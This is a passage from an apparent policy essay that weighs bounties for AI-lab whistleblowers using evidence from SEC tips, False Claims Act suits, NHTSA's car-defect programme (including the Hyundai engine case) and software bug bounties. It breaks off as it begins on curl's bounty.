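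A whistleblower profits from lying when the odds of fooling the court are higher than the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Suppose the reward is $3 million and the penalty is $300,000, a ratio of 0.1. If the court convicts innocent companies 10% of the time, a false report brings $300,000 in expected reward minus $270,000 in expected penalties, an average profit of $30,000. If the court convicts them only 5% of the time, she would lose $135,000 on average, so she keeps quiet.

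Whether the company breaks the law depends on when she reports. If she reports only real offences, breaking the law costs the company *F*(1 − *n*) on average, so it does so only when it expects to gain more. If she accuses it whatever it does, even a company that obeys the law expects to pay *pF*, so the extra cost of breaking the law falls to *F*(1 − *n* − *p*).

Suppose the fine is $10 million, and a court clears 30% of guilty companies and convicts 10% of innocent ones. If all reports are truthful, the fine deters any offence worth less than $7 million to the company. If there are also false reports, it deters only those worth less than $6 million. A company that stands to gain $6.5 million would therefore break the law only if there were false reports.

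Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, agrees that successful false reports weaken deterrence, but argues that the government should pay more when false reports are more likely to succeed, because a larger reward disproportionately increases true reports. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, however, raising the reward without raising the penalty makes lying more attractive. They criticise Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), for leaving out the chance that a court discovers and punishes the liar. If courts can punish liars, the government can raise the penalty along with the reward.

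The SEC doesn't fine people whose tips fail, so the deterrent to lying is a separate prosecution for perjury. Buccirossi and colleagues also model this second trial. If it has only a 5% chance of ending in conviction, the $300,000 penalty costs someone whose accusation fails $15,000 on average. She then needs only about a one in 200 chance of fooling the first court for a false report to be profitable on average.

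Retaliation also discourages lying. If the company will do $1 million of damage to a whistleblower's career whether or not she is telling the truth, and she is again sure to pay a $300,000 penalty if she loses, she gains from lying only if the court convicts innocent companies more than 39% of the time. The people most tempted to lie are therefore those the company can't hurt, such as people who have already left the industry.

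An employee can also profit from a false accusation without taking it to the regulator. In the $30,000 example, an innocent company expects to lose $1 million if the employee files, so both are better off if it pays her, say, $200,000 to drop the matter. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that employees should not have to report internally first to qualify for a bounty, because an internal channel makes such deals easier. Their main worry is that guilty managers will use the channel to buy silence, but employees could also use it to blackmail honest managers.

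The model's most important assumption, that the employee knows the truth, is also the one that fits AI safety least well. A researcher who thinks an AI model could help plan cyberattacks may honestly be wrong, and so may the regulator. Suppose the regulator wrongly penalises safe labs 30% of the time and clears dangerous ones 40% of the time. If the reward were $3 million, the penalty for a failed report would have to be about $1.3 million to make lying unprofitable. But a researcher who is right would then have a 40% chance of owing $1.3 million, and most people would keep quiet. Punishing only deliberate lies would be fairer, but it is hard to prove that someone lied about what an AI model might do.

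Fabrication seems to be rare. A policy brief from the FREE Network, an economics research group, reports "very few anecdotal cases" of malicious or false whistleblowing and says it is not a major problem in the United States. This suggests that investigators have caught few lies, but it is weaker evidence that few lies succeeded, because nobody would have recorded those as lies.

### A screening example

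Buccirossi and colleagues assume that every report leads to a trial. An AI safety office would have to choose which reports to investigate, and it could overlook valid ones among the rest even if nobody lied.

In the earlier example, an agency's reports rise from 100 a year (20 valid) to 1,000 (50 valid) once it starts paying. The SEC's annual reports don't give the time its staff spend on each tip or how often they misjudge one, so the other numbers here are assumptions. Each report takes five hours to read, and a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year. Reviewers wrongly reject 20% of the valid reports they read and wrongly pass 20% of the invalid ones to investigators. They can't tell which reports are valid before reading them.

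The number of valid reports that reach investigators is the number read, times the share that are valid, times the share of valid reports that reviewers recognise. With one reviewer and a bounty, 300 × 5% × 80% = 12 valid reports reach investigators.

| | No bounty, one reviewer | Bounty, one reviewer | Bounty, two reviewers | Bounty, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
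| Reports read in the year | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Valid reports passed on | 16 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Valid reports rejected or unread | 4 | 38 | 26 | 10 |
| Invalid reports passed on | 16 | 57 | 114 | 190 |

With one reviewer, the bounty makes the office worse at finding danger. The office receives 30 more valid reports than before but forwards four fewer, because most of them go unread. The bounty helps, despite the lower precision, if the office has more than 2,000 hours of reading time a year.

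Two reviewers find more dangers than the office did before, but possibly too late. If they read reports in order of arrival, they finish the year with 400 unread, an eight-month backlog. They would not reach a warning that arrives on 31 December until the end of August, and the company could have launched the model by then.

Hiring four reviewers clears the backlog but gives investigators more work. They receive 230 reports a year instead of 32, and only 17% are valid, down from half. If each takes 40 hours to investigate, the work grows from 1,280 hours to 9,200. The reviewers could be stricter, passing only 4% of invalid reports but also missing 40% of valid ones. Investigators would then receive 68 reports, and the office would lose 20 valid reports instead of 10.

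Bad reports are easier to handle when many of them come from the same person. Suppose one person sends 400 of the 1,000 reports, all worthless, and staff can recognise and discard them in minutes. Two reviewers can then read the rest and pass on 40 valid reports, which would take four reviewers without this shortcut. The SEC may be in a similar position with its two prolific senders, if their tips are easy to recognise. The same 400 reports from 400 different people would be much harder to discard, which is why the machine-written reports now reaching software bug bounties are a worrying precedent.

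An AI bounty open only to staff would probably attract far fewer reports than the SEC does. The SEC accepts tips from anybody, including investors and competitors, and about 38% of the people who won awards in fiscal 2024 were outsiders. But an office that covered only a handful of labs might have only one or two people who could judge a report about a model's capabilities, so a few hundred weak reports could overwhelm it.

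### Does paying only for success discourage weak claims?

The National Whistleblower Center and Extinction Bounties both argue that false reports are rare because only a successful case earns an award. Whether that is enough to deter them depends on how hard it is to file.

A person who cares only about money will file a tip when the chance of an award, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of filing. A one in 10,000 chance of $3 million is worth $300, so she will file if the form takes an hour and she values her time at $50. If filing costs her nothing, any chance above zero is enough, however careful the prosecutor is.

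But an engineer at an AI lab could lose her job and her equity by filing a report. A one in 10,000 chance of an award would be far too little to make up for that risk, so paying only for successful reports should discourage her from sending a weak one. It should have much less effect on a former employee who has already sold her shares, or on a stranger who has read a few news articles about the lab.

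An office could raise the cost for strangers by asking for a deposit, say $500, and returning it whenever a reviewer finds the report reasonable, even if it proves wrong. The person with the one in 10,000 chance would no longer bother, while an employee with good evidence and a 10% chance of $3 million would hardly notice the money. A deposit would make it harder to report anonymously, though, and the office shouldn't require one from people who don't want an award.

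Some evidence suggests that larger rewards need not lower quality where filing is costly. Under the False Claims Act, a person who wants a reward for exposing fraud against the US government has to file a lawsuit. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied court decisions that increased the financial incentives under that law, and found that both the number of suits and the percentage the government joined went up.

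## What False Claims Act rewards did to internal reporting and weak lawsuits

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, for a share of the money recovered. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986 after abuses by defence contractors. Researchers know more about people who report fraud under the Act than about people who tip the SEC, because most qui tam suits eventually become public, including the ones that fail.

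### How a qui tam suit works

Suppose Ana's AI company sells a model to a federal agency under a contract that requires certain safety tests. The model fails them, the company certifies that it passed, and the agency loses $10 million. A case like this is plausible, because the government already uses the Act against contractors who knowingly break cybersecurity requirements, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Ana's suit would have five steps:

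1. Ana files a complaint in a federal court under seal, which means that the government learns of the suit but her company does not. If she discusses it publicly, the court can dismiss it.
2. The Justice Department investigates. It has 60 days at first, but it can ask for extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join the suit or decline. The seal then comes off.
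4. The suit goes ahead against the company. If the department has joined, it can take the lead. If it has declined, Ana can carry on alone.
5. The case ends in a settlement, a judgment or a defeat. If the government recovers money, Ana receives her share.

Under the Act, the company could owe three times the government's loss, or $30 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the department joins the suit, Ana's share is 15–25%, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If she wins alone, it is 25–30%, or $7.5 million to $9 million.

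An SEC tip earns nothing if the agency doesn't act on it, whereas Ana can still win if the Justice Department declines to join her suit. This helps a whistleblower whose evidence the department has misjudged, but it also lets someone with a weak case put a company through years of litigation.

The Act does not require employees to report internally first, and it blocks suits that repeat one already filed. It also has no look-back period to hold an employee's place while she reports internally. If Ana gives the compliance office four months to respond and Ben files a suit over the same fraud in the third month, his suit will probably block hers. Employees have more reason to bypass their company under this Act than under the SEC's rules, so the Act is a demanding test of whether people still report internally when a bounty is available.

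The seal would work badly for many AI safety reports. If 120 days could be too long to wait at an AI lab, two years would be far worse, and during that time the company would not know that anyone had objected.

### What drug company insiders did first

Most insiders in successful suits against drug companies had tried to fix the problem internally, as Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello found in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 cases settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they sued, 18 had first talked to their superiors, filed an internal complaint, or both. Twelve said that the company dismissed their concerns and ordered them to do as they were told.

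Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had filed because friends or relatives encouraged them.

All 26 said the bounty had not motivated them. Eleven spoke of integrity, seven of justice and seven of protecting the public or helping others, while five feared being blamed if somebody else exposed the fraud. These answers are hard to trust, because the interviewees had received a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, and few people like to say they did the right thing for money. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The figure of 18 out of 22 is probably more reliable than the stated motives, because whether someone complained to her manager is a more factual question than why she sued.

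Reporting internally also exposed some of the insiders. The seal was supposed to hide their identities, but those who had already complained were obvious suspects once investigators appeared. Eighteen insiders described pressure from their companies, which for four of them included inducements such as a promotion or money to drop the suit. These four sued anyway, but the study could not include anybody who accepted such an offer.

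Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as a summary of conversations with 26 people. The sample is small and, more seriously, includes only people who won, as do the SEC's figures on award winners.

### Three court rulings that raised the reward

Dey and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012, including those that recovered nothing. They obtained court documents for 1,335 suits brought by employees. Of the 1,666 employees involved, 897 (54%) had clearly reported internally first.

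The 54% is much lower than the 82% among the drug company insiders, but winning does not seem to explain the difference. Employees who had reported internally reached a settlement 25% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had gone straight to the authorities. These rates imply that about 48% of the employees in settled suits had reported internally, slightly less than the 54% among all employees who sued. A more likely explanation is that the researchers counted an internal report only if the court documents clearly described one. A fraud complaint does not have to mention an internal report, whereas an interviewer can ask about one. The 54% is therefore best read as a minimum.

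In a 2019 version of the work, Dey and colleagues reported similar figures, with 50% of whistleblowers reporting internally and 30% of suits settling. They thought these figures raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But the figures don't show what the same employees would have done without a reward.

To estimate the effect of money, the 2021 paper used a feature of the American court system. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by a circuit's appeals court binds only the district courts below it. Three rulings made qui tam suits more lucrative in one region at a time:

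- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to interfere with settlements in suits it had declined to join. Whistleblowers there gained more freedom to negotiate, until another ruling in 2001 made large damages less certain.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- A 2007 case in the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far greater than the government's loss.

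The researchers compared the change at the affected courts with the change elsewhere over the same period. For example, if suits rose by 15% at the affected courts and 8% at the others, the estimated effect of the ruling would be seven percentage points. This method removes the effect of national trends, such as growth in healthcare spending, that would have increased suits everywhere.

| Measure | Average per court per year | Estimated effect of a ruling |
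|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.9 | 6.9% more |
| Share that employees had reported internally first | 16.5% | 1.3 points higher, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Share the department joined | 18.0% | 3.2 points higher |
| Share settled | 18.5% | 3.0 points higher |
| Length of investigation | 409 days | 36.5% longer |

The average share of internal reports is 16.5%, well below 54%, apparently because a court that received no suits in a year counts as 0%.

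These results count against the fear that larger rewards drive employees to bypass their companies. The statistical range for the change in internal reporting runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points, about 9% of the 16.5% average, to a rise of 3.3 points. A 40% relative drop would almost certainly have shown up in the results, but a 5% drop might not have.

Companies could also receive fewer internal reports even if the share of people suing who had first reported internally stayed the same. Suppose 100 employees sue after reporting internally and another 100 sue directly. A larger reward then persuades seven more people to sue directly instead of reporting internally, and seven more to sue after their internal reports went nowhere. The share who reported internally first is still 50%, but companies have lost seven reports. Since suits rose by only about 7% overall, any such loss was probably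 small compared with the number of suits.

The harder problem in applying this to AI is that the rulings increased an existing reward. Someone willing to bypass her company for money could already have done so. A safety bounty at an AI lab might raise the reward from nothing to $3 million, and introducing a reward could have a much larger effect than increasing one.

### Whether the extra suits were any good

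When rewards were larger, the government joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak suits, the share that the government joined should have fallen. Dey and colleagues conclude that the money brought out valuable information. They also cite the longer investigations as evidence, since the Justice Department tends to spend more time on suits it intends to pursue.

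The evidence that lawsuit quality did not collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improved. The averages appear to count courts with no suits as zeros. If so, a ruling that brings one suit of ordinary quality to a court that had none would raise both the average share of suits the government joined and the average length of investigation. This could account for much of the 36.5%.

The department may also have joined more suits in the Ninth Circuit for a reason unrelated to their quality. Once it had less control over settlements in suits it declined, it could join suits to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at the government's expense. To check whether the department had simply become more active in the affected regions, the researchers looked at False Claims Act cases it had started itself, and found much smaller effects in those cases. A general increase in enforcement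 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the department may still have paid extra attention to whistleblowers' settlements.

Even so, higher rewards brought more suits without an obvious fall in quality, which is encouraging. This is probably partly because qui tam suits are difficult to bring. A whistleblower almost always needs a lawyer, and a lawyer who expects to be paid from the award has a reason to turn weak cases away. An AI safety office could ask for a lawyer's signature, but this would deter some honest employees, and most lawyers would struggle to judge whether a model is dangerous.

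### What happened to whistleblowers' careers

The 897 employees who had reported internally described 505 firings in their court documents. About 60% of them said the company had ignored their report, and 6% said it had opened an investigation. These are accusations by people suing their employers, and companies that respond well to complaints are less likely to end up in court.

To measure longer-term effects, Dey and colleagues compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs. Afterwards, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3–8.6% (about $5,500 to $6,500) lower, but they were no more likely to go bankrupt or get divorced.

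This sounds much milder than the interviews with the drug company insiders, at least eight of whom described devastating financial losses. But the researchers had no pay records, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. The true loss could easily be larger, because a whistleblower's estimated income would not change if she lost half her salary but stayed in the same house.

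One estimate of the expected reward is about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. This may be too low, because the $3.8 million average seems to include courts with no settlements, which would count the chance of failure twice. The 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion in settlements, or about $3.6 million per suit, and 20% of that is about $710,000. Most suits still paid nothing, and the whistleblowers who were paid waited four years on average.

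For an engineer earning $557,000 a year, the median Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, an 8.6% loss would be about $48,000 a year. A $3 million award would cover that for decades. This comparison doesn't hold if she can no longer work at any leading lab. Only two of the 22 drug company insiders still worked in their industry after the settlement, and an AI researcher has far fewer employers to choose from than a drug salesperson.

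### Joined, declined and dismissed suits

The Justice Department has said that it joins about a quarter of qui tam suits. According to its *Fraud Statistics*, joined suits have recovered $53.1 billion since 1986 and declined suits $7.9 billion. If the department joined a quarter of the 18,253 suits filed in that time, the average recovery was roughly $12 million for a joined suit and less than $600,000 for a declined one. These averages are rough because many recent suits are still undecided, but the government is evidently choosing the more valuable cases.

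A suit that the government declines to join may still be valid. In fiscal 2022, declined suits recovered $1.2 billion, more than the $807 million from suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued. In fiscal 2025, declined suits recovered $2.3 billion, compared with $3.1 billion from the others. The 2025 totals are less certain because, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), they include large judgments under appeal, including a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen.

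The Department of Justice can decline to join a whistleblower's suit because the evidence looks thin, but also because the sum is small, its lawyers are busy, or the whistleblower's own lawyers can handle it. A May 2026 department memo lets government attorneys allow a whistleblower to proceed quickly with a new benefits fraud case if she and her lawyer are ready to do the work. The department keeps control and can still dismiss the suit if the allegations prove unsubstantiated.

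Dismissal is a stronger sign of a weak suit than the government declining to join it, and it is much less common. Grassley (2026) cites a Justice Department official's remarks that the government dismissed 25 suits over whistleblowers' objections in 2025, up from about six a year under the previous administration. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits in fiscal 2025. Grassley, who wrote the 1986 changes to the Act, worries that some dismissals have nothing to do with merit, such as when an agency withholds its support from a suit because it is embarrassed that it missed the fraud. Sidley's *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Major Justice Manual Revisions* (2026) describes a case in which the government's reasons for dismissal included the cost of litigation and disputes over privileged documents as well as flaws in the legal theory.

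The share of frivolous suits is between the small share that the government dismisses and the roughly 70% that never reach a settlement. That range is too wide to be very useful, but it may narrow, because the Justice Department announced on 18 September 2026 that it would evaluate every qui tam suit for possible dismissal. If it publishes its reasons, researchers can separate the baseless suits from those that were only expensive.

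The 1,297 suits filed in fiscal 2025 were a record, up from 980 the year before. The increase is some evidence that money attracts opportunists, but insiders are not the main cause. The Department of Justice's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* attributes much of the recent surge to companies and individuals who search public data for signs of fraud. These outsiders now file almost as many suits as company insiders, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative, Seeks Data Miners to Assist* (2026). The department welcomes them because they sometimes find real fraud. An AI bounty open to the public could similarly attract firms that test released models at scale and report every suspicious answer.

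Letting a whistleblower continue alone would help if an AI regulator had too few experts to pursue every good report. But it would be risky because the case is unsealed once the government has decided whether to take it over, and the whistleblower might then have to argue in open court about how a model could help someone build a weapon.

The right to sue on the government's behalf, known as qui tam, also faces constitutional challenges. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that on 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a 2024 ruling that qui tam suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officers, but sent two other constitutional questions back to the lower court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that other challenges are pending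 in two more circuits.

### How Britain read the American record

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking asked two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, to study American rewards for whistleblowers. The regulators visited American agencies and reported in July 2014. They advised against rewards, saying there was no empirical evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports.

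Their other objections overlap with the fears about AI labs. They thought rewards could undermine companies' internal channels, encourage malicious reports and tempt people to entrap colleagues for profit. They also complained that the American programmes were costly to run and paid only a few whistleblowers.

The economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo replied that several of these claims either had no evidence or contradicted the existing evidence. Their separate survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, describes the findings on extra information, deterrence and administrative costs as "rather encouraging".

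The regulators reasonably pointed out in 2014 that there was little good causal evidence on internal reporting. The interviews with drug company whistleblowers were already available, but they covered only those who had won. The estimates from the three court rulings, published seven years later, address the question much more directly, and they do not support the prediction that larger rewards would weaken internal reporting or reduce the number or quality of reports. The complaint that most whistleblowers receive nothing still holds, as does the worry about entrapment, which neither study tested.

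Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has since moved closer to the American approach. It had long paid informants small, discretionary rewards. In November 2025 it launched a scheme that offers 15–30% of the extra tax collected when a report leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million. A report that just meets the threshold could earn the informant £225,000 to £450,000.

The tax authority is separate from the financial regulators, so its scheme does not reverse their 2014 decision. Unpaid tax is also illegal and measurable in pounds, unlike most dangers that worry AI staff.

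## The US car safety bounty and its internal-first rule

The car industry has the closest working precedent for paying engineers to report technical danger. The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, which became law in December 2015, lets the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reward insiders who report dangerous defects. Its main sponsor, Senator John Thune, said it was modelled on the reward laws of the tax authority and the SEC, according to a comment from the National Whistleblower Center (2023). But Congress included an internal-first rule, which the SEC had rejected in 2011.

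### Who can claim

*Whistleblower incentives and protections*, the Act's text in the U.S. Code, limits awards to employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships, whereas the SEC accepts tips from anybody. NHTSA's final rule (Federal Register, 2024) includes former staff and people who work abroad. Car owners can report a defect to NHTSA but can't claim an award.

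As at the SEC, the award is 10–30% of the money the government collects, and the sanctions must exceed $1 million. In other ways the Act is less generous:

- NHTSA may pay nothing to a person who meets every condition. Whistleblowers' lawyers asked it to give up this discretion, and it declined.
- Only penalties under the vehicle safety law count. If prosecutors charge the company with wire fraud instead, the whistleblower gets no share of that fine.
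- The government must actually collect more than $1 million. If a company owes $3 million and pays $900,000, there is no award.
- NHTSA can't pay a person whose report rests on facts that another whistleblower has already submitted.

The report must also concern a defect or violation "likely to cause unreasonable risk of death or serious physical injury". If NHTSA decides that the danger was smaller, the person isn't legally a whistleblower and loses the Act's confidentiality, although a separate section still forbids retaliation. Commenters warned that this would discourage people from reporting, and NHTSA replied that the statute required it. The same wording would be worse in an AI law, because a researcher would have to predict how dangerous the regulator would find a model before she knew whether the regulator would keep her name confidential.

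### The internal-first rule and its exceptions

The rule applies if the company has an internal reporting mechanism that protects employees from retaliation. An employee who doesn't use it, or at least try to, can't receive an award. A call to a company hotline is generally enough. Ford wanted internal reports to be in writing, but NHTSA thought that unnecessary. The employee must tell the company broadly the same thing she tells the regulator.

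An employee can skip the internal report if she reasonably believes it would lead to retaliation. A company can't defeat this exception by pointing out that retaliation is illegal. Ford asked NHTSA to presume that a confidential channel is safe, but NHTSA refused because the content of a report can reveal who made it. That would often be true at an AI lab, where perhaps three people have seen a particular test result. Retaliation is also common enough that many employees could credibly claim the exception.

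She is also exempt if she reasonably believes that someone has already reported the problem internally, or that the company is already investigating it or otherwise knows about it. This applies to most cover-ups. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the lab already knows, so the researcher could go straight to the regulator. It is less clear whether she could do so if only her team leader knew. NHTSA left such questions to case-by-case judgement.

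NHTSA can also waive the requirement for good cause. The National Whistleblower Center wanted automatic exemptions for several situations, including an immediate threat to public safety. NHTSA replied that these situations might justify a waiver but declined to list them in the rule.

Even with these exceptions, the rule still binds an employee who has discovered something the company doesn't know, has a decent internal channel and has no good reason to fear using it. This group is small, but its internal reports are the most useful, because the company can fix the problem and may want to. The exceptions exempt the cases in which an internal report would mostly warn the people responsible.

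An employee can't be sure an exception applies until NHTSA decides on her award, which may be years later. A cautious employee will report internally even when she has good reason not to, and a frightened one may not report at all, as the SEC had feared.

"Internal-first" also overstates what the rule requires. Neither the Act nor the final rule requires employees to report to the manufacturer before NHTSA, or sets a minimum time between the two reports. A trade association for parts suppliers asked NHTSA to make employees tell the manufacturer first, and Hyundai asked for a waiting period between the reports. NHTSA rejected both requests because a company can fix a fault just as quickly when the regulator also knows about it.

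Employees have a strong reason to report to NHTSA right after reporting internally, because the programme, like the False Claims Act, has no look-back period to protect someone who tells her company first. NHTSA's tip form has a space for the date of the internal report, so an employee's safest course is to call the company hotline and then send the form the same day.

For an AI lab, this arrangement might work better than the SEC's. The lab would hear about the danger on the same day as the regulator, and the researcher would not have to wait for permission to speak. But she would still have to identify herself to her employer or argue for an exception.

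NHTSA also left out the SEC's limits on compliance staff. Wilson, Hodgkins and colleagues (2024), in *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule*, note that directors, officers, and audit and compliance employees can all qualify. A compliance officer could take a colleague's report to NHTSA and be exempt from reporting it internally because the colleague had already done so. The SEC wanted to prevent this kind of front running. But the only person to have won an award worked on a team that decided on recalls, and a strict exclusion might have disqualified him.

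### The Hyundai and Kia engines

Kim Gwang-ho joined Hyundai in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning. In 2015 he moved to the quality strategy team, which handles recalls (Jin, 2017, *Blowing the whistle in South Korea*).

That June, NHTSA asked Hyundai about engines that stalled. Hyundai did not consider the stalls a safety issue, partly because drivers got substantial warnings and responded to them, according to a recall chronology on NHTSA's website. Hyundai Motor America (2017) later told the agency that it had suggested an extended warranty, but that NHTSA's defects office was worried about stalls at high speed and preferred a recall. In September, Hyundai announced a recall of about half a million Sonata sedans and blamed manufacturing flaws.

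Kim believed that Hyundai knew the problem was wider. He cited a report from his team to management and argued that the design of the engine, the Theta II, was also at fault. He also argued that other models and cars sold in South Korea had the same defect. Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him, says Hyundai had greatly increased the engine's power without strengthening many of its parts. The firm says Hyundai adopted the team's design changes but ignored its recommendation of a full recall. Hyundai denied Kim's allegations.

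Kim told people inside the company first. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* found that he had raised concerns with others at Hyundai, who rebuffed him. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave the agency 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other faults. He then went to South Korean regulators and the local media.

Hyundai fired him in November for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media. Police searched his home the following February. After a South Korean government body ruled in his favour, Hyundai reinstated him but disputed the ruling, and he resigned on 16 May 2017, according to Daily Sabah (2017). Prosecutors eventually dropped the criminal case.

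The recalls grew in April 2017, when Hyundai and its affiliate Kia announced that they would recall 1.5 million cars in the United States, Canada and South Korea over the stalling risk, at a cost of about $318 million. On 18 May, nine months after Kim's visit, NHTSA opened investigations into whether the two companies had recalled enough cars soon enough. The Hyundai investigation alone covered 1,042,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021).

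Both companies settled in November 2020. The headline penalty was $210 million, but they paid only $81 million of it in cash.

| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia | Total | Kim's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government | $54m | $27m | $81m | $24.3m |
| To be spent on safety improvements | $40m | $16m | $56m | 30% of any amount the government later collects |
| Suspended unless they commit further violations | $46m | $27m | $73m | Undecided |

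NHTSA announced the award in November 2021, five years and three months after Kim first came to its office. It gave him the maximum 30% of the cash. He had asked for $41.1 million, based on the cash plus the safety spending, but NHTSA replied that this would be about 51% of what the government had collected.

An AI regulator would face the same conflict. It might prefer that a lab spend $56 million on better safeguards rather than pay it as a fine, but every dollar shifted from the fine to safeguards would reduce the whistleblower's award by up to 30 cents. NHTSA noted that in some other settlements the government had collected 30% or less of the total penalty.

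### What one award can show

There seems to be no public record of a second award. NHTSA lists only the Hyundai and Kia decision on its awards page.

Unlike the drug company whistleblowers in Kesselheim and colleagues' study, Kim has said that the money mattered. He learned of the American law from Hyundai's own training and expected the award to outweigh what he would lose in South Korea, according to the Inquirer's *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up* (2021). His case is decent evidence that a bounty can help prompt a serious and accurate report. It also shows that somebody who hopes for a bounty may still report to his own company first.

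His case barely tests the internal-first rule, though. NHTSA concluded that nothing barred him from an award, but did not specify in its order whether he had used a formal reporting channel or qualified for an exception. He would probably have been exempt anyway, because his own team had told management about the engine.

The programme's other numbers are too small to show whether paying whistleblowers undercuts internal reporting or invites weak claims. NHTSA counted about 300 possible whistleblower submissions between 2015 and 2024, or roughly 33 a year, including phone calls, letters and vehicle owner questionnaires as well as formal tips. It expects about 50 a year from now on, which is fewer than the SEC receives in a typical day.

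So a bounty for industry insiders has not produced many weak reports. But for most of that period few people can have known much about it. The Act gave NHTSA until June 2017 to write the rules, and the agency finished them in December 2024. It then delayed enforcement until 20 March 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). A better-known bounty might attract many more tips. NHTSA also has no dedicated whistleblower office and expects only one or two penalties a year large enough to support an award.

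NHTSA has not published the share of submissions that proved valid, and dividing one award by 300 submissions would give a misleading estimate of it, as it does at the SEC. Even Kim's accuracy is hard to measure. He reported 32 problems to South Korean regulators, and the recalls of May 2017 covered five of them (16%), according to Fortune (2017). But other recalls had already dealt with the engine, and allegations that hadn't yet led to a recall weren't necessarily false.

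The effect on internal reporting is also unknown. Nobody seems to have compared the number of safety reports inside car companies before and after 2015. NHTSA's new form could help a little, because it includes questions about whether people reported internally and, if not, why. If the agency published the answers, they would show how often people rely on the exceptions.

### An engine and an AI model as evidence

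Kim had advantages that an AI researcher would lack. Carmakers have a legal duty to recall dangerous vehicles promptly and to give NHTSA accurate information. NHTSA alleged that Hyundai and Kia had recalled cars too late and reported inaccurately. Kim's documents were valuable because they helped show what the companies knew and when. He did not need to prove that building a weak engine was itself an offence.

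The physical evidence was also good. Connecting rods broke and the cars lost power. In the worst cases, broken parts punctured the engine block, oil leaked out and the car caught fire. An investigator can take such an engine apart and count how many others have failed. For some other defects, the regulator can test a vehicle against a federal safety standard.

Even so, Hyundai and NHTSA disagreed in 2015 about whether the stalls were dangerous. Both accepted that the stalls had happened. With an AI model, the two sides might also disagree about whether a failure happened. A researcher might find that a model produces a workable cyberattack plan in 5 of 100 trials, while her company tries different prompts and gets none. Both could be reporting honestly. Neither result measures the chance that a real attacker would succeed, and there may be no recorded harm to count.

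Her evidence of what the company knew could be as strong as Kim's. A dated test log and a public statement that contradicts it would show that the company had misled people, even if experts never agreed on how dangerous the model was. An AI bounty modelled on the car programme would therefore work best for late, missing or false safety reports, provided the law required companies to report accurately.

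## Software bug bounties and the flood of AI-written reports

For many years, software companies have paid outsiders to report problems, and AI-written reports have recently flooded some of their programmes. In a bug bounty, a software owner pays people who find security flaws and disclose them responsibly. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) explains that the owner usually sets the payments in advance, based on the severity of the flaw and the software it affects.

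A company pays a bug bounty because it wants to fix the flaw before an attacker uses it, and it can pay without a violation, a penalty or a court case. The person reporting is usually an outsider with no job at the company to lose, and the company's engineers can check her claim by repeating what she did. A whistleblower at an AI lab would be an insider, and her employer might prefer that she stay quiet.

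Bug bounties therefore offer little evidence about whether staff would bypass internal channels. They are better evidence about whether payment invites weak reports, because an outsider can file one with almost no effort.

### Why curl stopped paying

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its developers put the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, founded the project and still leads it. A security team of seven, most of whom don't work on curl full time, checks reports of flaws.

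The curl project opened its bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*.

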